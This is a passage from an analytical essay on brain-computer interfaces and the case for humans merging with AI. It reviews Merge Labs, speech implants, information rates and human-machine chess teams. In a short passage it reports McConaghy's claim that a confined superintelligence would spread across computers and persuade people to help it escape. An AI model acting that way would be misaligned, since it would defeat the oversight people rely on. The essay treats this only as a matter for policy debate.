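Wiener had described a similar conflict in terms of slavery. People want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them but also subservient, and no slave can be completely both. He imagined that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have dominated their less intelligent owners. Merging would avoid this problem if it left no master or slave. But a fast connection doesn't by itself give two parties the same aims. Business partners can talk all day and still cheat each other, so Altman's argument works only if merging unites interests as well as brains and computers.

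Altman (2025) later sounded less urgent in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" and that many people would go on living much as before, though some would probably decide to "plug in". He proposed solving the alignment problem, meaning getting AI systems to act towards what people collectively want in the long run, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not include merging in these steps, but mentioned that very rapid scientific progress might produce fast brain-computer interfaces by 2035. If AI must first become powerful enough to help invent the interface, people can't rely on the interface to keep up with AI until then.

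McConaghy still presents merging as the answer to the danger from superintelligence, after rejecting the other options. He says locking the system up fails because a clever system will spread over many computers and talk gullible people into helping it. If developers add restrictions afterwards, users will keep finding ways around them. He also rejects simply accepting machines as the next step in evolution, because he thinks humanity wants a role in the future. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*, he compares people to ants, whose interests humans ignore because humans are so much cleverer. He argues there that slowing AI down would work only if every developer went along, which rivalry between the United States and China makes unlikely.

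McConaghy calls his alternative "bci/acc", a variant of effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technology. Effective accelerationists hope that many AI systems controlled by different parties would keep each other in check. McConaghy likes this idea but notes that it would not stop AI from overtaking people. He therefore wants human minds to run on what he calls a competitive substrate, or material.

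An argument by elimination must show that the last option works, as well as that the others have flaws. The options are also compatible. If countries slowed AI down by ten years, people who develop implants would have ten more years to improve them. McConaghy's path also ends with a mind that runs entirely on silicon. He insists in his slides that "it's all still you", and in the interview he says he hopes that some of the intelligences that exist in 100 years will at least be able to trace their history back to humans. Someone who wants people to survive in roughly their present form might regard that outcome as being left behind.

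### Merge Labs

Merge Labs, a company Altman helped found, made its plans public on 15 January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI was taking part in the seed round, a new company's first large round of fundraising. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) gave the total in its title, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) mentions another report of $250 million. OpenAI did not say how much it invested. It said Altman was a co-founder "in a personal capacity", so the company he runs was investing in another company of his.

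Core Memory interviewed the other founders. Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig knew Altman through an identity-verification project called World. Blania expected very capable AI soon, and became convinced that a device to help people imagine, create and understand things better was "equally important as AGI itself". The three consulted scientists from many fields and concluded that no existing approach would work. The scientific founders are Mikhail Shapiro, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who had been building ultrasound devices for the brain at the non-profit Forest Neurotech.

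Their plan is meant to avoid a trade-off that affects electrodes. An electrode gets the clearest signal right next to a nerve cell, but putting it there can damage the tissue and cause scarring, which weakens the signal over time. Even the deepest electrodes of this kind reach only a few millimetres into the brain. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres, and Norman says it can still detect details a tenth of a millimetre across. To make up for the distance, the company wants to add proteins to the nerve cells that would make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound. The device might at first sit on the membrane around the brain, and perhaps one day outside the head.

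Most of this can't yet be used as a medical device. The founders did not say how they would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes they would use gene therapy, and says no current therapy could spread widely enough and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania said the work would probably take many years and involved a lot of scientific risk. Like its rivals, the company plans to start with patients. Norman sees restoring lost abilities and adding new ones as points on the same scale, and Shapiro says they are designing something they would want to use themselves.

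Merge Labs' stated mission is to bring biological and artificial intelligence together "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI's stated reason was that BCIs would be a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. In these statements, neither company claims that people need the device to avoid being left behind. Bloomberg, however, described investors who expect AI to become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. A company can succeed by selling a better way to use AI even if the argument for merging is wrong, so its funding is weak evidence for that argument.

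### Competing, overseeing and aligning

Proponents often treat competing with AI, understanding it and controlling it as a single aim. In 2017 Musk suggested that a fast brain interface might solve the problems of both controlling AI and keeping people useful. The subtitle of McConaghy's essay on bci/acc is about competing with superintelligence, whereas *bci/acc*, McConaghy's longer slide presentation on the same idea, promises a way to manage the risk from it. But an implant that achieved one of these aims might do nothing for the others. A share trader whose implant let him trade as fast as a machine would be competing with AI, though he might understand less than before about why he was making each trade. A safety inspector might use an implant to follow what a model was doing without becoming any better at the model's job.

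Competing is the most demanding aim, because a merged person would have to do about as much as an AI system working alone, and at a similar cost. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* predicts growing populations of AI systems that copy and modify themselves, in an economy where humans cannot compete because they use more energy and reproduce slowly. A faster connection to a computer would change neither, because a person with an implant would still have to eat and sleep, and a child would still take some 20 years to grow up. If these are the disadvantages that matter, only uploading would remove them.

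An implant that made a lawyer slightly faster than other lawyers would be worth having, even if it left her far behind the best AI. Such competition between people is enough to create the demand McConaghy expects, and it could push people into getting implants they would rather not have. But if every lawyer had one, none would have gained an advantage over the others, and AI might be as far ahead as before.

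Overseeing machines requires less than matching their abilities. An air traffic controller doesn't have to fly better than the pilots, as long as she can see where the aircraft are and reach the crews in time. *Humanity's Next Leap* describes a similar goal when it argues that people will need a faster fusion of man and machine to keep their "collective grasp on the world". Not everyone would have to merge, since a few overseers with implants might be enough if others trusted them. Above all, the overseers would need useful information to receive through the implants. An implant that delivered the J-lens's list of words faster, for example, would not show them how the model uses those words.

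The third aim is to help align AI. Rosenblatt (2023), in *Accellerating Human Agency with BCI @ WBE Workshop 2023*, recommended BCIs as one of several neglected approaches to alignment, because they might make humans more capable. On this view, researchers are the people who need enhancing, so that they can solve problems that are too hard for them now. They would only need to find a method that works before someone builds a superintelligence, not keep up with AI forever.

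In another version of this aim, the enhanced human becomes the superintelligence. McConaghy asks whether people could align something 1,000 times smarter than themselves, and proposes starting with something exactly as smart as they are. If the first very powerful mind grew out of a person, it would begin with human values, and nobody would have to work out how to put them into a machine. But those values would be one particular person's, and people have often regretted giving one person a great deal of power. Unlike the sale of consumer implants, both versions also depend on timing, because an enhancement that arrives after the first superintelligence is too late to help align it.

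## What brain-computer interfaces can do today

An implant would have to carry a great deal of information to achieve any of these aims. The best ones in use transmit information about as fast as a quick typist. Almost all recipients have paralysis and use their implants to speak or move a cursor. Most implants send information only from the brain to the computer.

### From nerve cells to words

Nerve cells signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a nearby electrode can pick up. When someone tries to say a word, cells in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, fire in a pattern that depends on how the lips, tongue and larynx should move. They still do this after disease has cut them off from the muscles. A speech implant records these attempts to move, which is much more limited than reading thoughts.

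Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed one man with ALS for almost two years. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) names him as Casey Harrell. Surgeons had put four arrays of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, into the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The system turns his attempts to speak into words like this:

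1. It measures the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second.
2. For every 20 milliseconds, it counts the spikes at each electrode and measures how strong the signal is at the frequencies where spikes occur. This gives 512 numbers.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses the latest numbers to give a probability to each of the 39 speech sounds of American English and to silence.
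4. Language models search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both those sounds and ordinary English.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesiser can read them out in a copy of the voice Harrell had before he became ill.

To train the network, the researchers had Harrell try to say sentences shown on a screen, so they could match his brain signals to the right sounds. According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier report on the same implant, half an hour of this training was enough for 99.6 percent accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary. After another 1.4 hours, the system reached 90.2 percent accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The signals drift from day to day, so the network keeps training in the background on sentences Harrell has just spoken.

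The language models matter a great deal. If the network can't distinguish "b" from "p", the language model can still choose "I had a hot bath" because it is a much likelier sentence than "I had a hot path". In a 2023 Stanford study of another ALS patient, Francis Willett and colleagues' network got about 20 percent of the sounds wrong. If those errors were independent, only a third of five-sound words would be right, but the language model raised the share of correct words to 76 percent. Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, used no language model, and nearly 24 percent of the characters were wrong, mostly because the decoder misplaced the breaks between words.

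With this help, however, mistakes can come out as fluent English. One sentence that Harrell marked as wrong included the words "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll".

Moving a cursor requires a simpler decoder. It can use a weighted sum much like the one in Samuel's checkers program:

speed to the right = (weight 1 × activity at electrode 1) + (weight 2 × activity at electrode 2) + …

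A second sum gives the upward speed. The user imagines moving a hand towards targets on the screen while the computer adjusts the weights, and imagines squeezing the hand to click. Harrell needed about two minutes of this calibration each day before he could steer the cursor, and less than one minute after the researchers replaced the sums with a neural network. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a collection of the company's own publications, describes a variant for typing in which participants assign ten letters to ten imagined fingers. Some have reached 40 words a minute.

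### Inside the cortex, on its surface, or in a vein

The closer a sensor is to the nerve cells, the more it can record and the more surgery it usually needs.

| Sensors | What they record | How doctors place them | What users have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cortex | Spikes from single cells or small groups | Open the skull and pierce the brain | Speak with a vocabulary of 125,000 words |
| On the cortex | Combined activity of thousands of cells | Open the skull | Speak with a vocabulary of 1,024 words |
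| In a vein beside the motor cortex | Combined activity, more faintly | Thread the device up through blood vessels | Point and click |
| Ultrasound | Changes in blood flow, a second or more after the activity | So far in people, record through a window in the skull | Play a simple game while researchers watch the activity |
| On the scalp | Blurred activity of whole regions | Put on a cap | Pick letters by looking at them as they flash |

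Neuralink's operation is of the first kind. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon cut a disc out of the skull of Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the company's implant, so that a robot could sew threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex.

Electrodes on the brain's surface don't pick up the spikes of individual cells, but they don't damage the tissue beneath, and their signals can be very steady. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a man with ALS controlled a computer with six spoken commands for three months without retraining the decoder, with a median accuracy of about 91 percent. However, more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each of Harrell's four arrays were also still picking up spikes after 19 months.

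Synchron's device sits in a vein, so implanting it doesn't require opening the skull. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* reports that the device caused no serious brain or blood vessel problems in any of six recipients during the first year. A healthy person would probably accept this implant more readily than the others, but it is used for pointing and clicking, which a healthy person can already do with a mouse.

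Ultrasound is at an earlier stage in people. In 2024 Claire Rabut and colleagues used it to detect brain activity in a man as he played a video game and strummed a guitar, recording through an artificial panel he already had in his skull after an injury. Ultrasound tracks blood flow, which changes too slowly to follow speech sound by sound. Electrode caps need no surgery, but *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes language systems that use them as still limited in speed and practicality.

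Adding electrodes improves decoding, but each extra electrode helps less than the one before. According to the review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), decoding improves with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 256 to 512 helps about as much as going from 128 to 256.

### Speed and accuracy

On 28 October 2026, Neuralink announced on X that one participant in its speech study had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words intended) was 5.8 percent with a 125,000-word vocabulary. These are the company's own figures, and according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), Neuralink has not published a peer-reviewed paper on them and did not say what task the participant was doing or how stable the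 result was. The study's leader also presented the data at a medical conference.

The peer-reviewed results show how much speed and accuracy trade off. Willett and colleagues held the speed record at 62 words a minute until later in 2023, when Sean Metzger and colleagues reached 78 with electrodes on the surface of the cortex of a woman who had had a stroke. Among the studies listed in the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), Justin Jude and colleagues had the hardest case, a participant who was on a ventilator and had long been unable to speak.

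| Study | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, Harrell voicing the words | 125,000 | 30.6 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, Harrell mouthing them | 125,000 | 49.7 | 3.5% |
| Jude and colleagues, 2026 | 50 | Not given | 22% |
| Neuralink, 2026 (company figure) | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |

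Each of the six rows describes one person, and two describe the same man. If Neuralink's figures hold up, they show the best combination of speed and accuracy so far, since the only faster system made over four times as many errors with a far smaller vocabulary. But results vary a lot from person to person. Jude's participant had an error rate of 48 percent in the best session segment without a restricted vocabulary, and someone as ill as that participant may need an implant more than anyone else.

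Harrell's figures in the table come from copying sentences off a screen. In conversation he averaged 56 words a minute, but with more errors. His utterances averaged about 11 words, so at 99 percent accuracy per word, about 90 percent of them should have been flawless. He rated 53 percent as completely right at first, and another 13 percent after he had corrected them. He counted even "cat" for "cats" as an error. He had also switched to mouthing his words because it was less tiring, and this was faster but less accurate.

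This is a large improvement for Harrell, who previously managed 6.8 words a minute through people trained to understand him, or 6.3 by steering a mouse with his head. With the implant, he produced nearly two million words in more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job.

Text also leaves out intonation and arrives after a delay. The median wait for Harrell's system to finalise a sentence was 1.8 seconds with the newer decoder, and over 5 seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. Neurotech Reports describes another system from the University of California, Davis, that turned a participant's brain activity directly into a voice with no noticeable delay. He could change his intonation and sing simple melodies.

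El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes Musk's promise that within a few years Neuralink's output will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing". Decoders of attempted speech are unlikely to reach that speed, however good they become, because the user still has to attempt each word. Harrell communicated faster by mouthing words than by voicing them, and imagining them might be faster still. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that paralysed people only imagined saying, but got at most 74 percent of the words right.

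### Recipients and failures

Implanted interfaces are still rare. Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people who had received one in a trial by the end of 2023. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and, by its own count, more than 30 in November. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial of its implant, which remains experimental. This kind of trial can support an application to sell a device.

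In the best-known failure, many of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out of the tissue some weeks after his operation in January 2024. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 80 to 85 percent of his electrodes failed. Musk estimated that about 400 of the next recipient's 1,024 electrodes were giving signals. Arbaugh could still use his implant after Neuralink changed its software, which is less surprising if performance depends on the logarithm of the number of electrodes. Neuralink reports better signals in 18 of the 20 people who followed him and no serious harm from the device in anyone, but no outside group has published a check of these claims.

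BrainGate, the academic trial that Harrell joined, has the longest safety record. In 2023 Daniel Rubin and colleagues reviewed its first 14 recipients, who had lived with their implants for a combined 12,203 days. They found 68 problems caused by the device, six of them serious, but no infection inside the skull, no death and no lasting disability. The most common problem was irritated skin around the socket where the wires leave the head. Fourteen people are too few to rule out rare but severe complications. If a complication affects one recipient in 100, there is an 87 percent chance that none of 14 will have it. Someone who can't speak may reasonably take that risk, but a healthy person would have less to gain from an implant.

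### Counting the bits

To compare an implant with a cursor or a cable, researchers convert words per minute to bits per second. An English word takes about six characters, including the space, so at 75 words a minute Neuralink's participant produced 7.5 characters a second (75 × 6 ÷ 60). In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated, from how well people guess the next letter of a text, that English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At one bit per character, the participant's rate was 7.5 bits a second.

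The same calculation works for speech and typing. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation. The last column of the table instead uses 4.75 bits per character, the maximum possible with 27 symbols.

| | Words a minute | Bits a second, at 1 bit per character | Bits a second, at 4.75 bits per character |
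|---|---|---|---|
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3.6 | 17 |
| Harrell in conversation | 56 | 5.6 | 27 |
| Neuralink's participant | 75 | 7.5 | 36 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 16 | 76 |

The rate in bits therefore varies almost fivefold with what one assumes about English, but speech is about twice as fast as Neuralink's participant by either measure. Other estimates for speech fall in between. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues calculated about 39 bits a second for 17 languages. They predicted each syllable only from the one before it, but a listener who also uses the rest of the conversation finds each syllable less surprising and so receives fewer bits from it.

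These figures ignore errors, which also reduce the information that gets through. To repair a text, someone would have to mark the wrong words and supply the right ones. If a share e of the words is wrong, and each word is worth 6 bits, this leaves roughly

useful bits per word = 6 − 6e − H(e)

where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the cost of marking which words are wrong. For Neuralink's participant, e is 0.058, and the result is 6 − 0.35 − 0.32 = 5.33 bits a word, or 6.7 a second. Metzger's participant spoke 57 percent faster than Harrell did when he mouthed his words, but after this correction she sent 4.8 bits a second and he sent 4.6.

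Cursor speeds come from a different test. The computer highlights one square in a grid, the user clicks on it, and a correct selection counts for about as many bits as it takes to single out that square. Harrell scored 2.9 bits a second on a grid of 14 by 14 squares, or about one correct selection every 2.6 seconds. When he steered with his eyes instead, he scored only 0.8 on the same grid. On a grid with larger squares, however, an ordinary eye tracker scored 2.59 and his implant 1.67. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026) reports Neuralink's claim of a record 11.32 bits a second, which the company considers faster than most able-bodied people. It puts their average with a mouse at 8 to 10.

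The cursor's rate is higher than the speech implant's 7.5 bits a second only because the two are counted differently. The cursor test highlights squares at random, so each selection gets full credit. If the squares were letters and the user spelled out English, each selection would count for nearly 5 bits in the cursor test but only about 1 in the speech estimate. Counted the way the cursor test does it, the speech implant delivers 36 bits a second.

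Figures for the hardware are larger still. Harrell's implant supplies 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds, or 25,600 a second, from which the decoder extracts five or six bits of English. *Clinical Study*, a page by another implant company, Paradromics, claims more than 200 bits a second for the company's device, compared with about 40 for transcribed speech. But the company measured this before its clinical trials, so no patient was choosing what to send. A user could send 200 bits a second through the device only if they could produce that much.

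### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, think that users can't communicate much faster through a brain-computer interface than they already do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimated that people's behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing. An expert typist at 120 words a minute strikes about 10 keys a second, which conveys about 10 bits at about one bit per key. The rate is similar in memorising cards, which requires little movement. The order of a shuffled pack contains log₂(52!) ≈ 226 bits, and the fastest competitors memorise one in under 13 seconds, or some 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister count this as roughly the same rate because they are comparing orders of magnitude. Human senses take in something like a billion bits a second.

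"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through Neuralink at about 10 bits a second, however many electrodes the implant used. The paper suggests that he use a telephone instead, because telephones were designed to suit the speed of human language.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits a second. The tasks Zheng and Meister used mostly involve deliberate choices among a few options, such as keys or cards. Someone who trips on a stair and recovers makes many fast, precise adjustments to dozens of muscles without thinking about them, and counting those would give a much higher rate. This is a good objection if the estimate is meant to cover the whole nervous system, and it matters for implants that control a robot arm or a walking machine. It matters less for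 merging, because following a superintelligence would depend on deliberate thought rather than reflexes.

People may also think more than they can express. Someone picturing a room might have in mind details that would take minutes to describe, and an implant that read the picture directly would then convey more than speech does. Zheng and Meister suspect that this richness is mostly an illusion, because people who think they see a whole scene in detail often can't report what was in it. Behavioural experiments can't completely settle the question, because they measure only what people express.

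If the speed of thought is the limit, a faster channel helps only people whose present channel is slower than their thinking. Harrell went from about 0.7 bits a second to 5.6, and could perhaps double or triple that with better implants. A healthy person who talks to a computer already sends about 16 bits a second, so an implant a thousand times faster would be idle most of the time. The second premise of the case for merging, that people fall behind because information passes slowly between brain and computer, would then be false for anyone who can speak.

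### Writing into the brain

A merger needs to send information into the brain as well as out of it. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, today's speech implants send nothing back to the brain. Other devices send signals in by passing small currents through electrodes to make nearby nerve cells fire.

Cochlear implants, the most successful of these devices, are older than any speech implant. They stimulate the nerve of the inner ear, and many of the more than one million people who have received them can follow a conversation. Engineers could build them because the inner ear sorts sounds by pitch along its length, so they knew roughly where to stimulate for high and low notes.

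The parts of the cortex that handle touch and sight have similar maps. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes prosthetic limbs that let users feel touch and pressure by stimulating the cortex or the body's nerves. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported on a paralysed man who controlled a robot arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. Sensors in the robot's fingers triggered electrodes in the touch area of his cortex, so he felt contact as if in his own hand. With this feedback, the median time he took to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds.

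Stimulating the visual cortex produces small flashes of light called phosphenes. Eduardo Fernández and colleagues implanted 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been blind for 16 years, and stimulating some of them let her recognise a few letters and simple shapes. In 2020, Michael Beauchamp and colleagues found that people recognised letters better when the electrodes fired one after another to trace the letter's shape, much as a finger might trace it on their palm. Both results are remarkable for a blind person, but a sighted person can read letters far more easily from a printed page.

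Today's brain-computer interfaces cannot load knowledge into a brain, because engineers don't know where to put it. A touch on the index finger activates roughly the same place in everyone's brain, but a person's knowledge of French is spread over a vast number of connections between nerve cells, which form through that person's own experience and differ from another French speaker's. To load French, engineers would need to know how brains store words and grammar, how the particular brain has stored everything the new knowledge must connect with, and which connections to strengthen or weaken. They would also need to change those connections one by one, which no electrode can do.

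Animal experiments that seem to implant memories avoid the difficulty of working out how the brain stores them. In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues marked the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box, then reactivated those cells while giving the mice shocks somewhere else. The mice later froze in the harmless box. The researchers had linked the shocks to a memory of the box that the mice had formed themselves.

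In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity patterns from the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, while patients with epilepsy successfully remembered pictures. When they later stimulated the region with patterns based on each patient's own activity, performance on memory tests improved by about 35 percent. The stimulation strengthened what the patients were already trying to remember and added no new facts.

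Adding knowledge directly to a mind is hard even in language models, whose internals researchers can change without surgery. Researchers could swap the representation of Texas for that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku because the model had already learned about both. But nobody can add a new language to a model by setting its weights by hand, so developers train it on text, which is the equivalent of a person studying.

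### Healthy people

No published trial has put a lasting implant into a healthy person's brain to improve their abilities. Neuralink's speech study, *VOICE*, has six planned participants and is open only to adults with severe speech impairment. Outside any trial, the neurologist Phil Kennedy had a surgeon in Belize put electrodes into his own healthy brain in 2014. He lost the ability to speak for a while after the operation, and recorded his brain activity for a few weeks before doctors had to remove most of the hardware.

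Brain-computer interfaces that don't require surgery are common in experiments but far slower than typing or speaking. In 2025 researchers at Meta and their colleagues had 35 healthy volunteers type sentences on a keyboard while a machine measured the magnetic fields of their brains. The decoder got 32 percent of characters wrong on average, and 67 percent when it used electrodes on the scalp instead. The keyboard itself recorded the same sentences with very few errors.

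In 2019 Linxing Jiang and colleagues combined reading from the brain and writing to it in healthy people. They had five groups of three people play a game like Tetris. Two players in each group could see where the falling block should go. Only the third could rotate it, but that player couldn't see the bottom of the screen. The other two answered "rotate" or "don't" by looking at one of two flashing lights, and electrodes on their scalps detected which one. A magnetic coil then passed each answer to the third player's visual cortex, where a flash meant yes and no flash meant no. The groups got 81 percent of the blocks right. Each message carried at most one bit and took several seconds to arrive, so the players could have communicated more by talking.

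## Whether a merged human would keep pace and still decide

Suppose engineers overcame these limits, and a healthy person could exchange information with a computer far faster than by talking. The argument for merging is that she would then stop falling behind AI. Whether she would depends on how much of the delay comes from the connection and how much from her own thinking.

### The time a person adds to a task

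A person might need 100 hours to do a task without a computer. If a computer can do 90 hours of that work a thousand times faster, its share takes 5.4 minutes. She still has to do the other 10 hours of work herself, because she needs to understand the results and make choices. The task then takes 10.09 hours, so it gets done about 9.9 times faster, even though the computer works a thousand times faster than she does.

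In general, if h is the share of the work that goes through a person and the computer does the rest m times faster,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ m)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. When h is a tenth, the speed-up stays below tenfold even if the computer is a million times faster.

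Now suppose she spends 2 of her 10 hours communicating with the computer, and an interface makes that part four times faster. Those 2 hours would shrink to 30 minutes, and she would finish the whole task about 11.6 times faster than she did without a computer.

| Arrangement | Person's time | Computer's time | Times faster than the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 hours | None | 1 |
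| Person with a computer | 10 hours | 5.4 minutes | 9.9 |
| The same, with communication four times faster | 8.5 hours | 5.4 minutes | 11.6 |
| The same, with instant communication | 8 hours | 5.4 minutes | 12.4 |
| Person thinks and communicates ten times faster | 1 hour | 5.4 minutes | 92 |
| Computer alone | None | 6 minutes | 1,000 |

The last row applies only if the computer can also do the person's share of the work. Until it can, every team needs a person, and a better interface gives a team a small advantage. After that, the merged person takes about 80 times as long as the computer working alone, even with a perfect connection.

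These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much of her time the person spends communicating. If she spent nine-tenths of it communicating, the same fourfold improvement would raise the speed-up from 9.9 to about 30. Harrell, who could think of sentences much faster than he could get them out, was probably closer to that case. A healthy person is probably closer to the case in the table, if Zheng and Meister are right that deliberate thought itself runs at about ten bits a second.

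### Cyborg horses and improving machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that enhanced humans could keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies their book, they compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to compete with the Ford Model T. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car. But they argue that engineers would have racing cars long before they could build such a horse, even if they started on the horse 20 years before the first mass-market car.

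The analogy with cars and horses seems apt for predicting which technology arrives first. Carmakers didn't have to understand how a horse's muscles work, and AI developers trained today's models without a theory of intelligence. Improving a brain, however, means working with an organ that nobody designed and whose way of storing knowledge nobody can yet read. The analogy is weaker as a forecast of what people will do, because people had little reason to hold back cars for the sake of horses but might well hold back AI for their own sake.

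In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, the AI researcher Shulman (2023) thought the available enhancements would not let people keep up with human-level AI for "more than a few weeks or months". If people merged with computers, he expected AI research to keep improving the computer while the brain stayed much the same, so the merged humans would soon be "basically AI systems".

If the person and the computer each start by contributing 100 units of useful thinking, and the computer's contribution doubles every four and a half months, then after three years the computer contributes 25,600 units and the person still contributes 100, or 0.4 percent of the total. METR's estimates of the length of task AI can complete have doubled about that fast since GPT-4. Task length isn't a measure of thinking, so the percentage means little in itself, but any steady doubling leads to a similar result within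 a few years.

For the same reason, a one-off improvement to the person would help only temporarily. The pseudonymous writer niplav notes in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that if an interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once AI becomes twice as capable. At the rate above, that would take four and a half months. The advantage from a tenfold improvement would last about 15 months.

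In Overcoming Bias' *No Third AI Way*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that putting chips in or near people's brains could save their jobs only if ordinary brains still do some important tasks more productively than artificial hardware can. He thinks it hardly matters whether that hardware sits in a skull or in a distant data centre.

### Faster thought, early decisions and slower AI

Supporters of merging can answer that a deeper connection would speed up thinking as well as communication. In the table, a person who thinks and communicates ten times faster finishes the task 92 times faster than she could alone. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* gives some reason to think a deep connection is possible. It argues that machine-learning models already resemble the brain's cortex. Both are very large neural networks that learn mostly without labelled examples, so engineers might get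 them to work together.

But nerve cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, and an implant wouldn't raise that rate much. Most of the extra speed would have to come from moving thought out of the brain and into the computer, as Kurzweil and McConaghy expect. The research needed for this could help AI first. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that half-understood discoveries about how the brain represents knowledge might inspire AI researchers before biologists could use them. Shulman has the same worry about uploading. He considers it more powerful than an interface, because people could speed up and copy the uploaded minds, but thinks an advanced AI might have to develop it.

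Another reply is that people don't need to keep up for long if they use a brief advantage well. Shulman thinks enhancement would have to help mainly through "better initial decisions", such as how to align the first human-level AI. The improvement from 9.9 to 11.6 would let a research team finish a year's work in about ten months. The two months saved could matter a great deal if the team was close to a solution, but very little if it was ten years away. Shulman doubts that implants can greatly improve adult brains, because many differences in people's abilities arise while the brain is developing.

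The best reply is that people could slow AI down. One participant in *We have to Upgrade*, who had left a neuroscience doctorate to work on AI safety, had come to think substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. He wanted to delay the loss of human control over AI by about 20 years, and thought extra effort would do more to lengthen that delay than to speed up enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares also support enhancing people, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but they don't think it can replace halting AI research. Hanson allows that strong global coordination could reserve certain jobs for humans, even if machines were much better at them.

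With such rules, a merged person would compete only with other people, and a modest interface could be well worth having. But McConaghy recommended merging because he expected rivalry between countries to prevent a slowdown. If he is right, he can't rely on such rules to defend merging, and if he is wrong, people have less need to merge.

### Human-machine teams in chess

Nobody can yet test these arguments on people who have merged with an AI system, but people have worked closely with machines for decades, and chess has the longest record of this. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and from 2005 organisers held "freestyle" tournaments that allowed any combination of people and programs.

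ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports the most famous result, in which two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers against teams that included strong grandmasters. Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes Kasparov's explanation that using several engines skilfully could make up for being weaker at chess.

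*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of humans and machines, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008. Players said they could tell where they had an advantage over their program, even though it was already stronger than any human. This is good evidence that a person can add something to a superhuman machine.

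The human advantage did not last, though it is hard to say when it ended. In the Freestyle Battle of 2014, entrants could choose each round whether to play as a team or let an engine play alone. Intagrand won with 20½ points from 29 games (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*). Its members included Anson Williams, who had been winning freestyle events since 2007, so experienced people may still have helped. But serious tournaments were becoming rare. On a centaur chess forum, Ozymandias (2019) counted only three notable sponsored events in the previous decade.

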